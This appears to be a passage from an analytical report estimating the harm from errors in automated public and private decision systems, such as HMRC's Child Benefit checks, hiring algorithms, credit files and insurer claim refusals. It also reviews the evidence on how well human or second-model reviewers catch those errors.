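| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 (61%) | HMRC's latest count, with about 100 enquiries still open |

The 71% figure was a mistake in HMRC's records. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reported that Marks gave it to MPs in January. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), he told them two months later that HMRC had wrongly counted some cases it had assessed but never opened. In the corrected series, the December figure is 12,800. The 13,700 in The Detail is the March figure.

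The National Audit Office's press notice *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives the figure "over 8000". This appears to count only the 8,829 and omit the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared, although those families lost their payments too. A note to the same press notice gives the eligible share as 59%. The best count is the 14,400 in Marks's (2026) September letter to the Treasury Committee.

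HMRC was wrong about 61% of the families whose payments it suspended, but only 0.2% of all the families receiving Child Benefit. It had accurately forecast that the exercise would catch less than 1% of recipients who were still eligible, but a parent with a suspended payment could not have used that forecast to judge how likely the suspension was to be a mistake.

The auditors found that 38% of matched families in the rollout were ineligible, against 54% in the pilot. Running the payroll check later can't explain the gap by itself, because both years' figures include the families it cleared. HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone. The auditors agree that this probably made it easier to pass, and HMRC also says its late payroll check was more lenient than the original. If so, some of the 14,400 may not have been eligible.

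There may be errors in the other direction too. In January, Marks told MPs that about 5,600 people hadn't answered HMRC's letters or calls and that HMRC was treating them as having left the country. Most of the 9,300 findings of ineligibility came in the next two months. Some of those parents may have moved house within the UK or felt unable to deal with the form. In the pilot, according to The Detail, people overturned about 14% of such findings on appeal.

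### A harm account for the HMRC case

HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long it took to restart payments, but its weekly and monthly figures allow an estimate. The average enquiry began around 5 October 2025. If eligible families' enquiries began at the same time as everyone else's, and payments restarted when HMRC closed the case, the average eligible family got its money back around 22 November, after seven weeks.

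Child Benefit in 2025 was £26.05 a week for the first child and £17.25 for each other child. An average claim covers 1.7 children, so it was worth about £38 a week. Seven weeks for 14,400 families comes to £3.8 million. HMRC later paid all of this, so the loss is the cost of going without the money for a while, plus the time and distress. None of these has a market price, and the account below shows what three sets of assumptions give:

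| Loss to eligible families | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for £3.8 million | 5% of the sum: £0.2m | 20%: £0.8m | 50%: £1.9m |
| Time, at £12 an hour | 1 hour each: £0.2m | 3 hours: £0.5m | 8 hours: £1.4m |
| Distress | nothing | £63 each: £0.9m | £250 each: £3.6m |
| Total | £0.4m | £2.2m | £6.9m |

The £63 is the average compensation HMRC paid to the few people who received any. In the middle column, each wrong suspension cost the family about £150.

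HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, before costs, in payments to people who weren't entitled to them. That is 27 times the middle estimate of the harm and nearly nine times the high one. Someone who judges programmes by total harm would probably conclude that checking travel data was worthwhile, even the way HMRC did it.

The total doesn't justify dropping the payroll check, though, because most of the £60 million didn't depend on dropping it. The fair comparison is with what the check would have cost. If an experienced officer costs £25 an hour and takes ten minutes per family, checking all 23,794 would have cost about £100,000, or just over £4 a family. At the pilot's rate the check would have cleared 13% of them, saving an average of £20 in harm per family checked. It therefore passes the cost rule easily once the families' losses count. (With the low column's assumptions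 it saves only about £3 and falls just short, though that ignores the calls and paperwork that HMRC would also have avoided.)

The account leaves out eligible people who never replied. If 500 of the 9,300 "ineligible" families were in fact entitled and each went without £38 a week for a year, they would lose about £1 million in total. That would raise the middle total by nearly half, although the group is only about a thirtieth the size of the 14,400. The seven-week average also includes some much longer waits. HMRC confirmed about 700 families as eligible only after the end of February 2026, including some it had first ruled against.

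### Why complaints and compensation miss most of it

By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or one in every 280 families whose benefit was wrongly suspended. Averaged across all those families, that is 22 pence each. HMRC cited the compensation figures and its low number of complaints to the auditors as evidence about claimants' experience. It doesn't expect to pay much more, because no complaints are outstanding.

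The number of complaints stayed low throughout the episode, but it is poor evidence of how much harm was done. HMRC's complaints about Child Benefit as a whole didn't rise in October 2025, while weekly calls about these enquiries rose from 132 in mid-September to 3,205 at the end of October. A parent whose money has stopped calls to get it back, and once it arrives she has little reason to write a separate complaint. To get compensation, she has to ask for it and show that she suffered a loss or distress. The average award is only £63, so many people would reasonably decide not to spend an evening on it.

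Court settlements also undercount the people harmed. Michigan's US$20 million settlement went to about 3,000 people, although roughly 40,000 had been falsely accused. Australia agreed to compensation of A$112 million in 2020 and A$475 million in 2025 for broadly the same people and the same debts. The evidence about how much officials knew had changed in between, so the size of the payment depended more on the strength of the legal case than on the harm.

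### What the missing reviewer explains

In the Robodebt case, an officer who checked each letter but followed the same averaging rule would have sent the shop assistant the same bill for A$5,850. Officials who are told to apply a bad rule often do, as Dutch officials did in the childcare benefit scandal. The Australian government had been warned about the averaging rule in 2014, when lawyers in the social services department advised that raising debts this way would not be consistent with the law.

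Yet removing the officers was also why the agency needed averaging on such a scale. Much of their work had been collecting payslips, so the agency lost that data when it removed them. It makes little sense to divide the harm here between missing review and bad data, because the review was how the agency got good data.

If staff had handled the 40,195 automatic fraud findings in MiDAS and been wrong 44% of the time instead of 85%, there would have been roughly 16,500 fewer false findings, or about half. This probably overstates what reviewers would have prevented if the software took the cases that were weakest to begin with. Even on this estimate, about half the errors would have remained, with staff still working from unanswered questionnaires and badly matched wages.

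HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, suspended the payments, and Marks told MPs that no automated decision ended anyone's entitlement, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). But without the payroll record, the person suspending a payment had almost nothing to check the travel data against, so the human review was close to nominal.

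HMRC can't fully separate the families cleared by payroll records from those who sent in evidence, a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026). At the pilot's rate, an early payroll check would have spared about 3,000 of the 14,400 families. At most, it might have spared about 7,800: the 5,327 cleared by the late check plus the 2,500 whose cases closed before HMRC had run it on everyone. So between a fifth and just over half of the wrong suspensions came from dropping the check. The rest came from travel data that couldn't show who had really left, and from HMRC's choice to stop the money before asking.

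That choice may have mattered more than the check. Even in the pilot, with experienced staff and payroll records, 39% of the families whose payments HMRC suspended turned out to be eligible. In March 2026 HMRC restarted the exercise with the payroll check back in place, and it now gives families a month to reply before suspending payments. Slightly more than half of the first 650 or so cases it has closed still involved eligible families, not much better than 61%. But an eligible parent who replies in time now spends perhaps an hour or two on a shorter form, and her payments continue.

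## Whether errors fall repeatedly on the same people

HMRC's travel data didn't cover Dublin airport, so a Northern Irish family that flies home through Dublin every summer could be flagged every year. The account of harm from HMRC's checks counted each family once, and the harm would have been worse if the same families had lost their payments repeatedly.

Suppose 100 wrong decisions cost £60 each, or £6,000 in total. If each falls on a different household with £1,000 in savings, every household can cover its loss. If all 100 fall on one such household, its savings cover only the first sixteen, and the remaining £5,000 or so has to come out of rent and food.

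### Ten employers and one system

A qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use one system that treats her identically each time, the chance is 30%, because her ten applications amount to one. Employers may also share a few systems between them:

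| Different systems used by the ten employers | Chance that all ten wrongly reject her |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 0.24% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 1 | 30% |

She can expect three wrong rejections on average in every row. Each employer would also find the same thing if it audited its own refusals, namely that it turns away 30% of qualified applicants. No employer could tell from its own records which row it was in. (A shared system also has winners. The 70% of qualified applicants it likes get through everywhere, instead of at about seven employers in ten.)

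In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected by chance, given each system's failure rate. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than expected by chance. Two employers sharing the system in the example would score 30% / 9%, or 3.3.

They then tested whether systems that learn from the same data fail the same people. They trained models on 1,000 German loan records and on US census survey data covering 3.6 million people, for tasks such as predicting whether a loan was a good risk or whether someone had a job. In one version the models all learned from the same people's records, and in the other each learned from different people drawn from the same source. The models that shared data generally failed the same individuals more often, even though error rates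 were nearly identical in the two versions. The overlap was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

The pattern had exceptions, since models that share a component don't always share its mistakes. When the researchers adapted one large pretrained model to several image tasks, the results overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch, the opposite of what they had expected.

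### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows real applicants through four years of records from pymetrics, a vendor whose screening covered 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees, and the model either recommends an applicant or doesn't. The company reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance can affect their applications for most of a year.

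Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If each position had independently turned down applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the shares would have been roughly 3% and 0.02%. The 10% is about 3,600 people, but the 4% is only about 21, because 522 people applied for exactly ten positions.

The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies presumably used a mixture of recruiters and different software. In that experiment, the share of applicants who heard back from no company was close to what would be expected if each company had decided independently.

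Applying to more jobs lowers the chance of being rejected everywhere, though slowly. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers also limited each applicant to positions similar to those the applicant had chosen. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

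Nobody knows how many of these rejections were mistakes. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so some of the 21 may have been poor candidates for all ten positions. They also didn't see the employers' final decisions, though they think an applicant without a recommendation was very likely to be rejected.

They also found that pooling results across employers can hide a problem for a whole group. US guidance treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's as a warning sign. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But about 11% of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants had applied for at least one of these. New York City's rules for hiring audits appear to allow such pooling.

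### Language models that agree with each other

Employers that buy from different vendors may still make errors on the same applicants. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each of which picked one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen interviewees at random.

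Some of that 20% surely didn't suit the job. But when the researchers compared the models with human ratings, they found that the models also made similar mistakes, and that the more accurate models made the most similar ones, even when different companies had built them. If every employer upgrades to a better model, each will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may fall on the same people.

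In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied where agreement between the models comes from. They gave ten language models pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations and asked which one to call back. They tested each model after its initial training on large amounts of text, and again after further training to follow instructions. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model had chosen by coin toss, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% before the further training and 17.3% after it.

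Most of the increase came from the models agreeing about skills and work history, which is largely what an employer wants. But when the researchers varied only the candidates' names and graduation dates, the trained models excluded 20.1% of candidates presented as over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones. The study used short profiles rather than full CVs, and models small enough to run on a single chip, so the exact percentages may not hold for the systems employers use.

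Language models often disagree with each other. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models, including two versions of GPT-5, reached different final judgments on 39% of CVs. For the purposes of the table, ten employers using ten different language models probably have more than one independent system but fewer than ten.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that models don't reliably decline to rank candidates who are equally qualified. When a recruiter picks one of two equally good people, the other may be picked next time, but a shared system that always breaks the tie the same way rejects the same person every time.

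### When the number of jobs is fixed

Employers can lose from sharing a system too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that take turns hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm and it wrongly ranks a weak candidate second, the firm that hires second gets him. Had that firm made its own ranking, it would have assessed the remaining candidates independently.

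Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there are cases where each of two employers does better using the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither used it.

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that the danger to applicants is smaller than many people think. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. An applicant rejected by one employer can still be hired by another, because the person the algorithm ranks second is first in line once the top candidate has taken a job. On this argument, the 30% in the example overstates how many people would end up without work, since employers with vacancies would move down the list.

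They also doubt that a shared algorithm leaves the same people jobless year after year. A decent algorithm takes new experience and qualifications into account, and ten different algorithms can also reject the same person every year. A single algorithm may even be easier to check for discrimination.

This argument is convincing about the number of people without jobs, but less reassuring about who they are. If a shared fault keeps a qualified applicant out of a job, someone less suitable gets it, and the qualified applicant loses out every time she applies until the fault or her record changes. The argument also depends on a fixed number of places, which benefits don't have. When a faulty record stops one claimant's payment, no other eligible claimant receives it. Loans are in between, because a lender can usually make another good loan without cancelling one.

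In their 2022 article *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision isn't usually a moral problem in itself. It becomes one when the same algorithm, or several built on the same data, shuts a person out of a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. Creel has since suggested that employers add some randomness to their screening, according to Hedden and Raghavan.

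If each of the ten employers had a recruiter review a random tenth of its automatic rejections, and the recruiter always spotted mistakes, a qualified applicant whom the shared system rejects everywhere would have a 65% chance of getting through to at least one employer. The rate of rejection by all ten would fall from 30% to about 10%.

Ordinary reviewers would help in the same way. Reviewers who catch only 20% of wrong rejections look like poor value to any one employer, and the cost rule would probably remove them. But if ten employers' systems all wrongly reject the same applicants, such reviewers would get about 89% of those applicants through at least once. This fails if the reviewers all miss the same people, which could happen if they all see the same low score.

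### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday and got none of them. He sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's software had screened him out because of his race, age and disability. If he is right, his case is a much larger version of the ten-employer example. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

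On 16 May 2025 the judge preliminarily certified a collective for the age discrimination claim against Workday. That let the plaintiffs notify other applicants that they could join, and more than 15,000 have. She made no finding that the software had discriminated against anyone. Workday's figure of 1.1 billion rejected applications isn't evidence of discrimination either, because nobody has established how many of those rejections were wrong.

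Workday tried to stop the group claims in two filings on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which Workday says could include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. The company argues that it is a software vendor and that employers made the decisions. It says two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them.

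The other filing asks the judge to break up the age collective. To belong to it, a person has to show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections and didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it.

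Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If so, something else may explain the rejections. But people who sue over rejections have usually had many, so they would probably report similar results from both groups even if the features did some harm. A better test would follow all applicants across employers, with their ages, and compare results with the features on and off. The pymetrics records show that a vendor can hold linked data of roughly this kind.

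The court hasn't ruled on these arguments by Workday. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. A federal judge has separately refused to dismiss the California law claims, because Workday is headquartered in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

### The same CV with different scores

The danger of total rejection depends on a system treating the same person consistently, and some recruitment software doesn't. In *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International describes its tests of two platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. The testers set up ten identical job listings and ten candidates with identical CVs, and had each candidate apply for one listing. They also had all ten candidates apply for a single listing, and repeated the exercise for a second job. Both platforms gave different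 scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the gaps were large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection.

Random scores spread wrongful rejections across more people than consistent scores do. Suppose 1,000 qualified applicants apply to the same two employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the employers share a consistent system, both reject the same 300 people. If the scores vary at random, only 90 people are rejected twice, but 420 are rejected once, so 510 people are wrongly rejected at least once.

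Most people would probably prefer the random system if they didn't know whether they would be among the 300. But it gives the people it rejects no real reason, since the same CV might have passed an hour later. It also favours people with the time to send more applications. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues found that sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used one language model.

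A vendor could make its scores steadier by scoring each CV several times and averaging the results. That would remove some accidental rejections, but a faulty system would then reject the same people more consistently. The Privacy International tests suggest one such fault. Both platforms preferred generic CVs written by ChatGPT, even though these left out the candidate's employers and university. An applicant who writes her own CV could lose points at every employer that uses one of these platforms, on top of the random variation.

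### One wrong credit file

Lenders buy credit reports from a few bureaus, which collect records of people's loans and repayments. If a bureau wrongly lists a missed payment, every lender that buys the report sees the same error, and they may all refuse the applicant, even if they use different formulas.

Suppose 5% of good borrowers have a serious error in their file, and each lender refuses 80% of them. Each lender also wrongly refuses 2% of the rest, at random, so its overall wrong refusal rate is 5.9%. If each lender's wrong refusals fell at random across all good borrowers, fewer than one in a million would be refused by five lenders in a row. But about a third of the people with a serious file error would be refused by all five, so the share is about 1.6% of good borrowers. Nearly all the people refused five times would have a serious error in their file.

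The 5% comes from a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, which is old but still one of the most careful on US credit files. The researchers helped 1,001 people check their reports from the three national bureaus. About one in five got at least one report corrected after disputing it, and about one in twenty had errors serious enough to put them in a worse risk category than they deserved. An error may appear in only one bureau's file, and a lender that buys from another bureau wouldn't see it. The 80% is an assumption, and a small error would matter much less.

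A bureau may also sell a ready-made score, and lenders that use it then share the formula as well as the facts. The EU's highest court has held that a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote Citron and the law professor Frank Pasquale, who say lenders' methods had converged and failed together when economic conditions changed before the last big recession.

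Human review would help less at lenders than at employers, because reviewers at every lender would be reading the same wrong credit file. An underwriter could ask the borrower for bank statements, but on a £200 loan that would cost more than the loan earns. Correcting the file at the bureau costs roughly the same whether one lender uses it or fifty, and every lender that buys it afterwards gets the right information.

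## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The software can misjudge a credit file even when the file is correct. A reviewer then has to notice the mistake and change the decision. In the cost rule, q is the chance that she does both, and it is 60% in most of the examples so far. Evidence on routine decisions suggests it is often much lower.

Reviewers also reverse correct decisions. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks every case and corrects 30 of the errors, but also reverses 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28 or 29 new errors. If review costs £5 a case, the organisation has spent £5,000 to reduce the total by one or two errors.

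### When the software is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 40 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that the most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. So even among specialists who could see the image, q was about 46% for the most experienced and 20% for the inexperienced.

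Better software may make reviewers less alert. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The cost rule treats p and q as separate, but if q falls as p falls, review loses value faster than the error rate falls.

Some of the best recent evidence comes from hiring. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested 528 people, who made 1,526 shortlists by picking three of five candidates within four minutes. Without advice, or with even-handed advice, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no difference, and some people followed the AI even though they thought its recommendations were poor.

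The researchers had matched the candidates' qualifications, so no single shortlist contained an obvious mistake. The bias showed only across many shortlists, so a recruiter could review one vacancy carefully and miss it, while an auditor who tallied the results of a few hundred would see it quickly.

An experiment by the European Commission's research centre found that people resisted AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 hiring and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how well one of the applicants they chose had done on a test of arithmetic or trustworthiness. Some had no AI, while others had an AI that either ignored gender and nationality or used both.

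Staff followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but didn't follow either very often. Even when an AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. The discriminatory AI still influenced them. Staff working alone slightly favoured women, while staff using that AI favoured men. Because they ignored good advice and also picked up a bias, their overrides weren't aimed at the software's mistakes.

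The sums at stake were only a few euros, which may explain some of the indifference. But in interviews, staff gave reasons that would also apply at work. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI, and complained that they never found out whether a decision had turned out well. Feedback may not be enough, however. The Parliament Magazine reports on an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

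### People with AI against AI alone

Green compared 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms with research on whether people can provide that oversight. Twenty of the policies only restrict decisions made by software alone, so having a person click a button can satisfy them. The others call for reviewers to use discretion or give "meaningful" oversight. Green found that the vast majority of studies suggest people can't reliably provide this kind of oversight. For example, police officers in London believed live facial recognition matches three times as often as the matches were correct. US judges often erred in the other direction by overruling recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

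The EDPS lists mistakes that organisations make in planning. One is to assume that software doesn't influence a reviewer's judgement. Police in Durham, England, had the final say over which suspects could join a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed a risk score. Another mistake is to assume that a person and a machine together must be better than either alone.

The largest test of that assumption is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which pools 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The same researchers' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments,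 mostly on older kinds of AI, found that people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone and 0.23 worse than the better of the two, so better models haven't removed the problem.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the 2024 analysis, in which the task was to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people with the AI 69%, and people alone 55%. At those rates, the AI would get 270 of 1,000 reviews wrong and the people using it would get 310 wrong. If they corrected 54 of its mistakes, a q of 20%, they would also have to overrule it 94 times when it was right.

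These averages cover very different tasks, including writing, and few of the experiments had someone check a finished refusal, so they are better evidence about people taking advice than about people auditing decisions. Still, a decider that drops reviewers because its software does better without them may have a valid reason.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Both can be true, because an explanation that makes people follow the AI helps whenever the AI is right. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch. A reviewer with the payslips can easily check "Refused because declared income exceeds £1,200", but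 not "Refused because of a low overall score".

### Cigna's doctors

Many US states expect a company doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each diagnosis with the tests Cigna accepted for it and flagged any mismatch. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

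At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for two months.

Former executives said that refusing a claim after a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims. The software made it cheaper to refuse them. Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without review when it considered adding the test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. The doctors' signatures met a requirement for review, but q must have been close to zero, since the doctors saw nothing that could have changed their minds.

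Cigna didn't answer detailed questions, but it called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. The case shows how little review took place, but the extent of the harm is unknown because nobody has published the share of refusals that were wrong.

Cigna wrongly refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. When he objected, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent doctor eventually approved the test. More time would have helped the first reviewer, but the second presumably had enough time and was applying a bad rule.

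### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority used software to give childcare benefit claims a risk score, and officials examined the riskiest by hand. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why a claim had scored highly.

Reviewers often found something wrong, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. The Dutch tax authority read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who had received €12,000 in childcare benefit and couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of her own share might have to repay all of it. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, many falling into serious debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

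The demands were correct on the authority's reading of the law, which higher courts accepted until 2019, so it is hard to say that reviewers missed errors. The officials also saw only the flagged files, so they couldn't tell that other families, whose files nobody had checked, had the same missing signature. A review of the rule or a random sample of all claims might have exposed both problems, while more officials reading flagged files would have produced more demands for repayment.

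### Managers and lenders with less discretion

Two studies found that outcomes improved when people had less discretion. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), followed 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Among managers choosing from similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If their exceptions had reflected something useful that the test missed, those hires should have stayed longer.

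The study measured how long people stayed, and an employer may care about other things. It also has no data on how rejected applicants would have done. It is good evidence that managers' exceptions were poor on average, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer reading the red applications would have found people the test had misjudged.

Howell and colleagues, in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied US government-backed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Black-owned businesses got these loans mostly from online lenders with automated systems, particularly in places with more racial prejudice. When traditional banks automated their processing, they also lent more to Black-owned businesses. Automation made small loans worth processing and left less room for staff bias.

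The lenders in that programme carried no credit risk, so their software mostly processed applications rather than predicting who would repay. The result supports taking loan officers out of paperwork, but it is much weaker evidence about a scoring system that learned from decades of unequal lending. There is little comparable evidence for ordinary credit. HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a case study that ambiguous loan applications need human judgement, but it doesn't measure the effect.

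### When reviewers do catch errors

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a software fault produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, which Green mentions as an exception to the general pattern. The staff could compare the score with details of the allegation and the family's records. HMRC's pilot staff also had other information to check when they used payroll records to clear 527 families.

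Access to information from outside the system is probably the most important condition for reviewers to catch errors. A reviewer who sees only the score, or only the data that produced it, can check little more than the arithmetic.

People also rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing it, according to evidence cited in *Trusting the Tool*. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off only 67 times, replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38 cases and improving their answer in 29. The 38 cases are 7% of all assessments, but this figure isn't comparable with the radiologists' results because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but it made the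 resulting estimates worse.

Reviewers need an easy way to correct the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. Many case-handling systems probably have this fault, since agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form and a reason. Reviewers also need the authority to act. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

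Training may make reviewers a little better at rejecting wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of a sample of the public followed wrong advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy. The cadets were no more willing than the public to follow right advice.

Reviewers should also get fewer and harder cases. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer reads about 49 sound ones for every mistake, and her attention is likely to drift. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the 2024 analysis, combining people and AI worked best where people outperformed the AI. Exceptions-only review targets those cases more than reading every routine refusal does.

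Planting errors is another way to keep reviewers alert. Airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. A benefits agency could mix some deliberately wrong refusals into each reviewer's queue and remove them before any letters go out. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters suggests that this would work, since visible flaws in the AI kept the recruiters reading, but it tested weaker software, not planted errors.

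Planted errors would at least measure q, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, q is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because obviously absurd refusals will make the reviewers look better than they are. An organization that says its reviewers provide a safeguard could run this test in a few weeks.

### A second model as the reviewer

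A language model can read a file for pennies, so a decision-maker might use one model to check another. This works only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that on one multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers to a question was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no connection, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would by chance.

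Suppose one such model decides 1,000 cases and gets 80 wrong. A second, equally accurate model would get only 8% of those 80 wrong if its errors were independent of the first model's. With a correlation of 0.56, it would get 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%, of them wrong. Its q, the share of the 80 it gets right, is therefore about 40% instead of 92%.

The second model also shouldn't make the final decision, because it is no more accurate than the first. It is more useful for picking out the cases a person should read, which are those where the two models give different answers. The table is based on the assumption that the person corrects 60% of the errors she reads, at £5 a case.

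| Who checks the 1,000 decisions | Cases a person reads | Errors among them (of 80) | Errors left | Cost per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads everything | 1,000 | 80 | 32 | £104 |
| Second model, independent errors | 147 | 74 | 36 | £17 |
| Second model, correlation 0.56 | 65 | 32 | 61 | £17 |
| Weaker model (66% accurate), correlation 0.07 | 348 | 44 | 54 | £66 |

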